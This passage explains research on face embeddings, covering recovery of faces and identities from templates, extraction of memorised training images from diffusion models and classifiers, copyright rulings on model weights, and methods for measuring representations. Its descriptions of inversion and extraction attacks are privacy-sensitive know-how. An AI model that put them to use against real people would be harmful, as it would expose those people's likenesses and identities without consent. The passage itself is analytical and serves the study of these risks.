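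Much of this loss comes from the diffusion models. Even when they were given the general network's embedding of the photograph, the similarity was only 0.10 to 0.17. Arc2Face, which generates images directly from face embeddings, reached 0.24 and 0.28 on the two face networks' scales. Han and colleagues probably had much more success partly because their diffusion model was also designed to take face embeddings.

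In the last task, the program had to name the person. Rubab and colleagues computed CLIP's embeddings for 500 celebrity names and picked the name whose embedding was closest to each translated face embedding. The name was correct 63.0 and 61.0 percent of the time for the two transformer face networks, and about 17 percent of the time for the two convolutional networks. Random guessing would be right 0.2 percent of the time, and CLIP's own embeddings of the photographs gave the right name 88.7 percent of the time. With 4,000 names to choose from, the name was still correct 49.5 percent of the time for one of the transformers.

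The program was much worse at detecting when a person wasn't on the list. Rubab and colleagues removed half of the celebrities from the list and set a threshold at which the program wrongly named 1 percent of those removed. At that threshold, the best face network correctly named only 25.9 percent of the people still on the list.

The difference between transformers and convolutional networks remained when both were trained with the same formula on the same photographs. The convolutional network got 24.7 percent of the names right, and the transformer got 63.0 percent. Zhong and Deng had found that the two designs matched faces almost equally accurately with enough training images. Two networks can evidently be similarly good at matching faces and still differ in how much a linear map can extract from their embeddings. However, Rubab and colleagues warn that four networks are too few for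 a general conclusion about designs.

### Does a recovered face have to have been stored?

What someone recovers with the help of an embedding may have been stored elsewhere, as the naming task shows. The face networks learned to tell people apart, but they never learned anyone's name. CLIP supplied the names, and the embedding helped to pick one out. This worked only for people CLIP had seen often enough with their names. Rubab and colleagues used the number of photographs a person has in LFW as a rough measure of fame. The program correctly named 11.6 percent of the pictures for people with one photograph, and 95.2 percent for people with more than 50.

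In Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues' experiments, the generator turned 512 numbers into a picture with 786,432 numbers, so most of the detail in the skin, hair and background had to come from what it had learned from its training pictures. When Rubab and colleagues put the embeddings through random weights, the diffusion models still drew a plausible face, but nearly the same generic one every time. A realistic face is therefore no evidence of what was in the embedding.

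Several faces can also fit the same embedding. Dai and colleagues give their generator random numbers along with the embedding, so it can produce different drawings from the same one. Han and colleagues drew five faces from each embedding. The embedding gives no way to choose between faces that fit it equally well, whereas a stored picture would show which one was correct. Shen and colleagues show drawings from two earlier methods that pass a face network's test even though their facial features visibly differ from the original's.

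A compressed photograph on a computer is a list of numbers that needs a decoder, yet everyone agrees that the computer has stored a picture. Needing a decoder is therefore no reason to deny that something is a picture. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows that an inversion network trained on ArcFace embeddings draws the wrong person from the embeddings of another face network, AdaFace, but a decoder for one file format also fails on files in another.

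A compressed photograph and a face embedding differ in how much the decoder adds to the picture. A program that opens compressed photographs works for any subject and has no stored faces to draw on, so the file has to specify whose face it is, where the shadows fall and what is on the wall behind. A generator trained only on faces can draw nothing but faces, however little the embedding specifies, and it fills in the missing detail from its training. In this respect, an embedding is more like the word "Iceland", which lets anyone with an atlas find the right page and copy the coastline from it.

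An embedding contributes more than a word or label would. Han and colleagues used the same generator and translator for every face, so these can't explain why most of the drawings matched the right person. The information that made one drawing resemble Anna and another resemble Maria must have come from their embeddings. That information was enough to describe people who appeared in neither the generator's instructions nor the translator's training pictures, whereas a label would only work for people the system already had information about.

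The generator invented Anna's skin texture and the wall behind her, but that does little to protect her privacy. An operator that has deleted her photograph but kept her template still has enough information for someone else to produce a likeness of her, possibly one that other facial-recognition systems would accept.

It's just as risky to assume that anything missing from the drawing was missing from the embedding. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues found that some of their drawings had the wrong age or ethnicity, or lost an extreme expression or head position. They suggest that the embedding may not capture enough detail about these properties. But Hill and colleagues used probes to estimate the head angle from an embedding to within about six degrees, so a generator may fail to use information that the embedding contains. Rubab and colleagues' drawings lost most of the person's identity,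 but a linear map from the same face embeddings to CLIP preserved enough of it to pick the right name out of 500.

George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *From Measurement to Mitigation*, where they tried and failed to recover a recognisable face from the embeddings of general image networks such as CLIP and DINOv2. The outcome depends on the generator and on how much computing power the researcher uses, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that the embedding is private.

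## Do the weights of a trained network contain its training pictures?

If a developer trained a face network on pictures of a woman, those pictures helped to set its weights. When an operator deletes her photographs and template, the weights stay the same in every copy of the network. Whether the weights hold anything like a picture depends on the kind of network, the size of the training set and how often each picture appeared in it.

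### How many bytes there are for each picture

ArcFace's weights take up about 43 bytes per training photograph. Chen and colleagues' 4-megabyte phone network would have less than one byte per photograph if it were trained on the same set.

Image generators are much bigger, but so are their training sets. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) reports 890 million weights and 160 million training images for Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that draws pictures from written prompts. At four bytes per weight, that is about 22 bytes per image, just enough for the words "a woman in a red coat", while a picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers.

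Stable Diffusion therefore can't hold its whole training set either, but it has room for a few of the pictures. Its weights take up about 3.6 gigabytes. A thousand compressed photographs of 100 kilobytes each would fill less than 3 percent of that, and the average space left for each of the other images would hardly change. A network also needs to learn what its pictures have in common only once, so if the weights already encode what skin and hair look like, a particular portrait takes up less extra space than it would as a separate file.

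### Rebuilding pictures from a small classifier

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues rebuilt training pictures from the weights of small networks that sort pictures into two classes, even though a classifier only has to output the right label. One network was trained on 500 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels to distinguish vehicles from animals. It had two layers of 1,000 units and about 4 million weights, or 8,000 per picture. Each picture consists of only 3,072 numbers, so the weights had plenty of room to store the pictures.

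The method uses a mathematical result about where training ends up. As *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) explains, the weights of certain networks approach a point that meets the standard conditions for solving this problem:

make ‖θ‖² as small as possible, while yᵢ φ(xᵢ, θ) ≥ 1 for every training picture i

Here θ is the list of weights, xᵢ is a training picture, yᵢ is its label (1 or −1), and φ is the network's output. In words, the weights should be as small as they can be while still classifying every training picture correctly by a fixed margin. One of the conditions is:

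θ = λ₁y₁g₁ + λ₂y₂g₂ + … + λₙyₙgₙ

Each gᵢ lists how much the output for picture i would change if each weight changed slightly. The λ's are zero or positive, and λᵢ is zero for any picture that the network classifies by more than the minimum margin. The weights are therefore a sum with one term for each training picture at that margin. Haim and colleagues started with random pictures and adjusted them and the λ's until the sum came close to the actual weights.

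In the simplest case, the network is a single unit that multiplies and adds, and gᵢ is the picture itself. Suppose it learns from two pictures of two pixels each, (1, 0) with the label 1 and (0, 1) with the label −1. The smallest weights that produce both labels are (1, −1), which is the first picture minus the second. But the pictures (2, 1) and (1, 2), with the same labels, would lead to the same weights. Nobody could tell from the weights which pair the unit had learned from, because there are only two equations for four unknown pixel values.

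The vehicle and animal network gives about 4 million equations for 1.5 million unknown pixel values, so the search might succeed. A face network with 65 million weights, trained on 5.8 million photographs of 37,632 numbers each, would give about one equation for every 3,400 unknowns. Even if the mathematical result applied to such a network, the equations couldn't determine the whole training set.

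The original method also depended on an unusual choice of starting weights. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) reports that it works with ordinary starting weights if training includes weight decay, a common technique that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. The paper also extends the method to networks with more than two classes. Both changes bring the method closer to everyday practice, but they don't solve the problem of having too few weights for too many pictures.

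### Image generators that return their training pictures

The training formula of a diffusion model comes much closer to asking for memorisation. Training adds noise to a picture and rewards the network for recovering the original. If x is a noisy picture and σ is the strength of the noise, the output with the lowest average error is a weighted average of the training pictures:

D(x) = (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

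wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The output with the lowest average error is a weighted average of the training pictures, in which those closer to the noisy picture count for more. For example, if the training set is two one-pixel pictures, one black (0) and one white (1), and the noisy pixel is 0.4, the best output under strong noise (σ = 0.5) is 0.40, a grey that is in neither training picture. Under weak noise (σ = 0.1), it is 0.00005, which is practically black. The noise is weak by the last steps, so a generator that had learned this formula perfectly would always finish on a training picture. Generators produce new pictures partly because they never get that close to the lowest possible error.

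Carlini and colleagues looked for training pictures that Stable Diffusion does reproduce. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training set. Each picture starts from different random noise, so the 500 normally differ. When many were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a memorised image and compared them with the training set. They found 94 copies with an automatic similarity measure and slightly more than a hundred by eye. One was a portrait of a woman, which appeared when the prompt was her name.

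So even among the captions most likely to work, fewer than one in 3,000 produced a copy. Summaries of this research often give a much larger number. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety problems in diffusion models, credits Carlini and colleagues with extracting over a thousand images from generators that take prompts. But most of these images came from small generators that don't take prompts, which the researchers had trained themselves on CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 training pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) puts the number from these generators at 1,280, or about 2.5 percent of the training pictures. It also points out that the attack required a training set the researchers could search and several generators trained on different parts of it. Someone with only one generator's weights couldn't have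 used this method.

Later attacks needed less computing power or less outside information. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) cut the computation needed for the search by several orders of magnitude, using the fact that a memorised picture can appear after a single step of noise removal. He extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, Deep Image Floyd and Midjourney v4. *Responsible Diffusion* describes a method for generators that don't take prompts. It trains a classifier on the generator's own pictures, then uses the classifier's categories to steer the generator.

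For someone worried about her own face, the most relevant case may be a generator that another person has adapted to draw her. Hobbyists train a public generator a little further on a handful of photographs, and many post the resulting weights online. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack that exaggerates the difference between the adapted generator and the public original, which pushes the generated images towards the added photographs. Without access to those photographs, the attack recovered around a fifth of them in most tests, a far higher share than anyone extracted from Stable Diffusion itself.

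### What makes memorisation more likely

Duplicates are the best-documented cause of memorisation. Carlini and colleagues had the most success extracting images that appeared at least 100 times in the training set. Each repetition trains the network further to lower its error on the same picture, so a portrait copied by a hundred websites gets about a hundred times as much training as a family snapshot posted once. *Responsible Diffusion* also reports that duplication clearly correlates with successful extraction and that removing duplicates reduces memorisation.

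Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't entirely prevent a generator from reproducing its training pictures. Webster found that generators whose developers had removed duplicates still reproduced what he calls template verbatims, which are training pictures that come back largely intact but with some part changed. For instance, a shop might use one photograph of a sofa for every fabric it sells. A program that searches for identical files would keep all the versions, so the generator would still be trained on the same room hundreds of times.

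*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* cites findings by Somepalli and colleagues that the captions used as prompts in training also strongly affect how likely a generator is to reproduce a picture. A plausible reason is that a rare name that occurs with only one portrait identifies that portrait exactly, while "a woman smiling" fits millions of pictures.

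A small training set leaves more weights for each picture, and long training gives the network more time to fit each one. Developers can reduce the resulting memorisation with differentially private training, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single picture. They can also plant test pictures, known as canaries, and check afterwards whether the network has memorised them. *Responsible Diffusion* warns that canaries may underestimate how much a network leaks when it memorises little.

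### Traces of training pictures in networks that make embeddings

A network that produces embeddings can't output pictures, so researchers have to test for memorisation indirectly. *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023) describes a test for self-supervised networks, which learn from pictures without labels, as DINOv2 does. The researchers cut a piece of background out of a training photograph, such as the water around a swan, and computed its embedding. They then found the public photographs with the most similar embeddings and used the objects in them to guess the missing object.

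A correct guess alone is weak evidence that the network remembers the photograph, because water birds often appear with water. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a second network that had never seen the photograph. If the first network leads to the right answer more often, it must have retained something specific to that photograph. The study found this effect in several self-supervised networks. The effect grew with longer training but stayed about the same with a larger training set, so a large training set may protect pictures less than the average number of bytes per picture would suggest.

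The test usually recovers only the kind of object in the picture, and it requires a piece of the original photograph to start from.

None of these experiments used a face network, and there are reasons to expect one to reproduce less of its training pictures than an image generator does. Its training rewards telling people apart, not redrawing photographs. ArcFace's training also used each photograph only about sixteen times.

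The most obvious store of information about the training set is the layer of reference directions that Deng and colleagues discarded, which would take up about 174 megabytes. Each person's reference direction lies near the middle of the embeddings of their photographs, so it works much like a template, and the methods that draw faces from embeddings might well work on it. A developer who publishes the network with this layer also publishes something close to a template for each person in the training set.

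Even without that layer, the network may place photographs of the same person closer together if that person was in its training set. The trained network's embeddings of those people were about 30 degrees from their reference directions. If two photographs of one person deviate from her reference direction in unrelated ways, they are about 41 degrees apart. The average was 61 degrees for the celebrities that Rubab and colleagues tested. Their photographs may simply have been harder, but networks generally fit their training pictures better than new ones. Someone with several photographs of Anna might therefore be able to tell from their embeddings whether she was in the training set. He would already have to know what she looks like, so he would learn only that the developer had used her pictures.

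### What courts have decided

Courts have had to decide whether weights can be a copy in the legal sense. The High Court of Justice decided the leading English case, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, on 4 November 2025. Getty Images, a photograph agency, accused Stability AI of taking millions of its pictures from the web to train Stable Diffusion.

By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its most direct copyright claims. It accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures. Getty's remaining copyright claim was about importing an "infringing copy" into the country. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this definition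 because making them had involved copying its photographs.

The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this. In her view, it wasn't enough that copies existed while the weights were being made. She wrote that the weights "are not themselves an infringing copy and they do not store an infringing copy" (quoted by the law firm Wiggin, 2025).

The judgment is weaker evidence about memorisation than that sentence suggests, because Getty didn't claim that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its photographs. The court therefore didn't have to weigh the findings of Carlini and colleagues or Webster against those of other experts. Getty did win a small part of its trade mark claim, because some generated pictures carried its watermark. A watermark that appears on a great many training pictures is an extreme case of duplication, and a generator can learn to draw it without retaining any of the photographs.

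The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025 because reasonable lawyers could disagree about what "infringing copy" means. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal is about how to read the statute, so even a win for Getty wouldn't establish that the weights hold its photographs.

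A week after the English judgment, a regional court in Munich reached the opposite result on different facts. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the language models had memorised the lyrics and that this counted as copying, even though they existed in the models only as numerical weights. OpenAI indicated it would appeal, according to Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025).

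The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. In the Munich case, GEMA had shown that the model reproduced the lyrics, while Getty had conceded that its photographs weren't in the model. In July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused a news agency's request for an interim order against OpenAI. According to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), the court explained that a language model doesn't ordinarily retrieve its training documents. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions like the reproduced lyrics that decided the Munich case.

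### What "contains" can mean

Weights don't contain training pictures the way a computer contains photo files, which a program can open, copy or delete without affecting anything else. Even for the portrait that Stable Diffusion reproduced, no known block of weights holds that portrait and nothing else.

A network could also contain a picture in the sense that someone can get it back on request, as long as the request doesn't supply most of the picture itself. Stable Diffusion starts from thousands of random numbers, and a person who searched long enough for the right ones might get it to draw something close to a photograph that wasn't in its training data. But the copies that Carlini and colleagues found came from many different random starts with the same short caption. A name takes perhaps 20 bytes, far too few to describe a portrait, so nearly all the detail must have come from the weights.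 It's reasonable to say that the weights contain those pictures, as a compressed file would.

Nearly every training picture influences the weights, if only slightly, so in the weakest sense the weights contain nearly all of them. But that influence may leave nothing that anyone could recover. The déjà vu test detects something between slight influence and a recoverable picture, since the network retains a fact about one particular photograph but not the photograph itself.

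If a woman's photographs were in a face network's training set, they influenced its weights, and the network may process her face slightly differently from one it wasn't trained on. Researchers have extracted training pictures from image generators and tiny classifiers, but this isn't evidence that anyone could recover her photographs from the face network.

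## What do machine-learning researchers mean by "representation", and how do they measure it?

Machine-learning researchers will say that a network represents a face even if it keeps only information about the face, not a picture of it. Some use "representation" for any activations. Others reserve it for activations that a later stage could easily use, or for those that actually affect the system's output. Two researchers can therefore seem to disagree about what a network represents when they have only tested different things.

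### Three levels of representation

Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, sort these uses of the word into three levels:

| Level | What makes an inner state a representation | Typical tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It carries information about something | Checking whether activations vary with a property of the picture |
| 2 | It carries useful information in a usable format | Linear probes, similarity measures |
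| 3 | The system uses it | Stitching networks together, changing activations |

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it varies with other than by coincidence. In this sense, a face network's first-layer activations represent the photograph, and a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. This is enough for much of engineering, because a researcher can study how far an embedding compresses a photograph, or whether it keeps exactly what a task requires, without settling whether it is really a representation.

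But at this level green leaves represent past sunlight, and nothing counts as a misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches left for an object on her right, and most people would say her visual system had misrepresented its position. Yet her visual system carries as much information about the object's position as it did without the glasses, since someone who knew about them could still work out the position from her brain activity. Level 1 is also hard to apply to imagination, because there may be nothing in the surroundings for the state to vary with.

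At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to one of the system's goals and be in a format the system could use. This helps explain what a network's later layers are for, because a layer that can only preserve or lose information about the photograph (Level 1) can still make more of that information usable. Whether a format is usable depends on the user, and Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which only someone with the key can read.

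Level 2 also allows for mistakes. Suppose a brain area responds both to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. If its task is to detect people, its response to a socket is an error. But the researcher has to assume that this is the task, and Level 2 provides no way to settle a disagreement with a colleague who assumes a different one. A system can also contain usable information that doesn't affect anything.

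At Level 3, the state has to affect what the system does. People who watch a cloud of moving dots can judge which way most of them are drifting. Their brains also carry information about the paths of single dots, but perhaps only some of this information affects the judgement. A researcher who finds out which states affect it can explain how the system works and identify which state caused a particular mistake. The drawback is that Level 3 excludes states that will matter only later, such as the memory of a foreign sentence that someone has memorised by its sound but can't use until she learns the language.

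Head angle in a face embedding can count as represented at one level but not at another. Hill and colleagues could easily decode it with probes, but it has little influence on whether two photographs match. Researchers could therefore truthfully write both that the embedding represents head angle and that a facial-recognition system doesn't use any representation of it.

Baker and colleagues don't regard a higher level as better. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, they informally asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representation and which they used when publishing. Some used a lower level in their publications than in their thinking, and nobody used a higher one.

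### What is a "feature"?

The word "feature" causes a similar confusion. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a blog post by a philosopher, collects examples from well-known papers on how networks work. Olah and colleagues use the word for parts of the network when they write that "early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", but in the same paper they use it for parts of a dog when they describe units that recognise dog-related features such as heads. A 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for things like a dog's snout or the colour red, but sometimes for units or for directions in activation space.

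The post recommends distinguishing between vehicle and content, as philosophers do for brains and maps. The vehicle is the inner state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a map, a blue line is the vehicle and a river is the content. In InceptionV1, the activation of a curve detector is the vehicle, and a curve at a certain orientation is the content.

Separating content from vehicle makes it easier to see what a piece of evidence supports. The content is what a classifier represents, such as dogs or merely fluffy things, and the vehicle is what carries that content, such as a single unit or a direction across many units. Parde and colleagues showed that identity is spread over all the units of an embedding, which is a finding about the vehicle. Researchers also use sparse autoencoders to find directions that are candidate vehicles, but naming those directions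 makes a claim about content, and the low scores Chiaburu and colleagues reported were for the naming.

A reader points out another ambiguity in a comment under the post. Some researchers identify features by statistical patterns in the activations, while others look for whatever affects the whole computation. This is close to the difference between Level 2 and Level 3.

### What a probe can show

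A linear probe jointly tests whether the information is present and whether a weighted sum can recover it. This restriction makes sense because a unit in the next layer also starts by calculating a weighted sum. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

A researcher can also use a more powerful probe, but the probe then does more of the computation itself. If there were no limit on the probe's power, even the pixels of a photograph would count as representing the person's identity in a usable format, because a face network used as the probe can recover identity from them.

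Marshalkin (2026) shows in *Position* how much the choice of probe matters. Some companies estimate people's ages from photographs, for instance to keep children off adult websites. European data-protection law defines biometric data partly by whether the data can uniquely identify someone. Whether an age estimator's activations could identify anyone therefore matters legally, even though the system outputs only an age.

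Marshalkin tested 14 networks, including seven that estimate age. He averaged each layer's activations across the picture and compared photographs by cosine similarity, as a facial-recognition system would. He set each threshold so that 1 percent of pairs showing different people matched. On LFW, the collection of internet photographs, ArcFace missed 0.23 percent of pairs showing the same person. The best age estimator, a commercial one, missed 27 percent even at its best layer, and the worst missed 95 percent.

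He then kept the networks' weights fixed and trained a new final stage to identify people from the activations, using ArcFace's formula and a large collection of labelled faces. This cut the commercial age estimator's misses on LFW from 27 percent to 2 percent, so its activations evidently contained much more information about identity than he had found with cosine similarity. They still fell well short of ArcFace's, with misses of 67 percent for photographs taken 30 years apart and 28 percent when one photograph was a profile.

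As Marshalkin points out, an age estimator with a new final stage is a new facial-recognition system. The experiment shows what the age estimator's features "contain", but not what the original network computes when it estimates an age. To find out whether information about identity affects the estimated age, researchers would have to remove that information from the activations and see whether the estimate changed. Baker and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a security system verifies a person's identity from a recording of her brain activity, regardless of what that activity does in her brain.

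This works even if the network wasn't trained on faces. The same procedure reduced an ImageNet object classifier's misses from 76 percent to 9 percent, which was better than any of the age estimators except the commercial one. General visual features can be quite effective for identifying people if a new stage learns to combine them.

Marshalkin, who works for the company that makes the commercial age estimator, overstates his results when he concludes that the age estimators perform "at or near chance". If a network had no information about identity and accepted 1 percent of the pairs that show different people, it would miss about 99 percent of the pairs that show the same person. At that same 1 percent rate, the commercial estimator missed only 27 percent before he added anything to it. His narrower claim, that age estimators fall far short of the standards for identification systems,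 is well supported.

### Comparing networks by their similarities

Researchers must choose a property to look for before they can use a probe. To compare two networks as a whole, they can use representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. RSA compares the relations among pictures instead of individual units, because each network arranges its activations differently. Researchers show the same pictures to two systems, one of which can be a brain, and calculate how different the activations are for every pair of pictures within each system. They then check whether the pairs that differ most in one system also differ most in the other.

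Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a related measure that researchers often use for networks:

CKA = (sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ) / (√(sum of Kᵢⱼ²) × √(sum of Lᵢⱼ²))

K is a table of similarities between pictures in one network, L is the corresponding table for the other network, and the sums run over all entries. To calculate K, the researcher first takes each unit's activations and subtracts their average over all the pictures. For pictures i and j, the researcher then multiplies each unit's two results together and adds up the products over all the units to get Kᵢⱼ. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. CKA is therefore similar to the cosine similarity of two embeddings, but it compares whole tables of similarities.

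Take three networks with just one unit each, which produce these activations for three pictures:

| Picture | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, facing the camera | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Anna, in profile | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Maria, facing the camera | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Networks A and C separate the two women, while B separates the two head positions. Each unit's average is 2. Subtracting it leaves 1, 1, −2 for A and 1, −2, 1 for B. The tables are then:

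- K, for A: 1, 1, −2 in the first row; 1, 1, −2 in the second; −2, −2, 4 in the third
- L, for B: 1, −2, 1 in the first row; −2, 4, −2 in the second; 1, −2, 1 in the third

Multiplying the matching entries in the tables for A and B and adding the products gives 9. The squares of the entries in each table add up to 36, so the CKA of A and B is 9 / (6 × 6) = 0.25. Every entry in the table for C is four times the matching entry for A, so the CKA of A and C is 1, even though the high number is Maria's in C and Anna's in A.

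Rotating a network's activation space or multiplying all its activations by the same number does not change CKA. This suits face embeddings, because neither operation affects which photographs match. CKA also depends on how much the activations vary along each direction in both networks, according to *System identification of neural systems* (2023). In the face network that Parde and colleagues studied, head angle lies along directions with little variation. Two face networks could therefore have a CKA close to 1 even if only one of them kept the head angle.

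A score also means little unless we know what chance would produce. If we shuffle which picture is which for network B, the three possible arrangements have CKAs with A of 0.25, 0.25 and 1. Their average is 0.5, so the 0.25 in the example is no evidence that the networks have anything in common.

### A face network compared with 33 patients

Grossman, Gaziv and colleagues (2019), in *Convergent evolution of face spaces across human face-selective neuronal groups*, used RSA to compare a face network with human brains. Their volunteers were epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains to find the source of their seizures. Across 33 of these patients, 96 electrode contacts responded more strongly to faces than to places or patterns. Each patient saw one or two of three picture sets, each with ten faces, and pressed a button whenever a picture appeared twice in a row.

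Grossman and colleagues calculated how different the recorded brain activity was for each of the 45 possible pairs of ten faces, and compared these differences with those in each layer of a face network called VGG-Face. In two of the three sets, the brain differences were significantly correlated with those in two intermediate layers. The third set, which had the fewest contacts, showed a similar trend that wasn't significant. The earliest layers didn't match the brain recordings, and neither did the last layers, which produce similar activations for different photographs of the same person. When the researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones, the match almost disappeared.

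Grossman and colleagues suggest that these brain areas encode how a face looks in a particular picture rather than whose face it is. As further evidence, they gave the network other photographs of the same celebrities and compared its activations with the original recordings. The match got worse when the celebrities had a different expression or haircut, or had turned their heads by about 45 degrees, and it disappeared for profiles. Removing the background or the colour made no significant difference.

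These tests showed the new photographs only to the network. As Grossman and colleagues acknowledge, the patients' brain activity might have stayed the same if they had seen them too. The patients' task was to spot repeated pictures, not to identify people, and most of the faces were unfamiliar to them.

The most important limitation is that a network with the same design as VGG-Face, but trained to classify objects, matched the brain recordings in a similar pattern. General visual features may be enough to produce the match, so it isn't evidence that learning to recognise people led both the brain and VGG-Face to arrange faces alike.

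The study gives good evidence that a trained network and these brain areas arrange the same few faces in partly similar ways. It can't show that they produce the arrangement by similar steps, or that the brain uses it to recognise anyone. Evidence about use has to come from interventions. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which electrically stimulating a face area made people see something like a face, and others in which damage to it impaired face recognition but spared other visual abilities.

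### Testing what a system uses

Stitching compares networks in a way that takes later layers into account. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, connect the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another through a small layer trained to translate between them. They keep this layer simple so that it can't do much of the task itself. The stitching penalty is the combined network's error minus the error of the network that supplied the upper layers. If the penalty is near zero, the upper layers can use the other network's activations.

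The single layer of weights that Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues put between a face network and the image generator Arc2Face did a similar job.

But a low penalty doesn't prove that two layers record the same things. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues connected a late layer of one small convolutional network to a much earlier layer of another, and the combined network could still be highly accurate. They suspect that the translating layer produces activations that differ from those the second network's upper layers normally receive but lead to similar results.

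A more direct test is to change some activations and see what happens to the output. Take the earlier three-number embeddings of Anna facing the camera (0.8, 0.6, 0.1), Anna in profile (0.8, 0.6, −0.1) and Maria facing the camera (0.6, −0.8, 0.1). Suppose the system matches two photographs if their cosine similarity is at least 0.5. A researcher can make two changes to Anna's first embedding:

- If she changes the third number from 0.1 to −0.1, the embedding becomes the same as the one for Anna in profile. It still matches Anna's photographs and not Maria's.
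- If she changes the second number from 0.6 to −0.6, the similarity with Maria's embedding rises from 0.01 to 0.96, and the similarity with the original embedding falls to 0.29. The system now matches Anna's photograph with Maria's.

So the system uses the second number to tell the two women apart, but it doesn't use the third for matching.

It matters that the effect is so specific, because adding random noise to an embedding would also change which photographs match, just as a stroke can change what a person does, but neither would show what the affected state represented. A change with no effect is also hard to interpret, because other units may compensate. Researchers can change any activation in a network precisely, whereas interventions in a brain often affect a whole region at once.

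### Are networks converging on the same representation?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) drew a much bolder conclusion from similarity measures in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that networks with different designs, tasks and training data increasingly represent things in similar ways. As vision networks and language models get larger, they also become more alike in which things they represent as similar. Huh and colleagues suggested that all these networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and compared this model to Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

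To compare a vision network with a language model, researchers use pictures that have captions. The vision network processes the pictures, and the language model processes the captions. One way to measure their agreement is to count shared neighbours:

mKNN = average over all items of (neighbours shared by the two networks / k)

An item is a picture with its caption, and k is the number of nearest neighbours compared for each item, usually 10. Suppose a picture of a harbour has ten nearest neighbours in the vision network. If the captions of three of those pictures are also among the ten nearest neighbours of the harbour's caption in the language model, the item scores 0.3.

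*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks would seem to agree more even if they had nothing in common, partly because they usually have more activations per layer, which raises measures like CKA. In a space with far more dimensions than there are pictures, random embeddings are nearly at right angles to one another, so every network's table of similarities looks much the same, with high numbers where a picture is compared with itself and numbers near zero elsewhere.

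Larger networks also tend to have more layers. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of the other and reported the highest score, so more layers meant more chances of getting a high score by luck.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, so that they no longer belonged to the pictures. Each time, they again took the highest score over all pairs of layers. They then calculated:

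calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

Here, s is the score with the right captions, and τ is a threshold that scores with shuffled captions exceed at most about 5 percent of the time. If s is 0.4 and τ is 0.3, the calibrated score is 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision networks and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. CKA scores correlated with the language model's capability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. This measure needed little correction because the number of neighbours shared by chance depends on k and the number of items, not on the size of the network.

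Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close neighbours, but that there is little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement. Convergence on neighbours is the weaker claim, because two networks can place the same things close together and still differ in their overall arrangement. They call their view the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

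*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that this comparison mixes two differences between the measures. Counting shared neighbours is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on how large the similarities are. Either difference could explain the contrast between their results.

You and colleagues therefore added a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores distances. For each network, they found the set of 1,023 links that connects all 1,024 items with the smallest total length, then counted how many of these links each pair of networks shared. After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs shared more links than expected, and larger networks generally shared more.

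They then also required the distances to agree. Each shared neighbour or link counted as:

w = exp(−|ln(d₁ / d₂)| / t)

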